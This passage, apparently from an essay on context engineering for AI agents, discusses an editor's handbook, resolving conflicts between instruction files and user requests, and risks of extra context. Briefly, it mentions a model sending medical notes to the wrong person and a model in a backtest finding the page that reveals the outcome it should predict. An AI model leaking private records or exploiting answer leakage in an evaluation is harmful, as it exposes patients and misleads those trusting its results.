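Breunig edits the handbook, so he has an interest in the subject lasting. His comparison also supports giving an agent more context in some cases, because a colleague who knows the background to a request is less likely to misunderstand it. The comparison is strongest when instructions conflict. If one file tells an agent to be proactive and the user tells it to wait, the agent needs to know which instruction takes priority. Adding one sentence about which source to trust settled most of the conflicts between outdated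 instruction files and newer code.

Extra context can also cause harm even when the model isn't distracted by it. A model that reads medical notes perfectly can still send them to the wrong person. In a backtest, a model that is better at finding relevant facts in a long context is also more likely to find the page that reveals the outcome it is supposed to predict.
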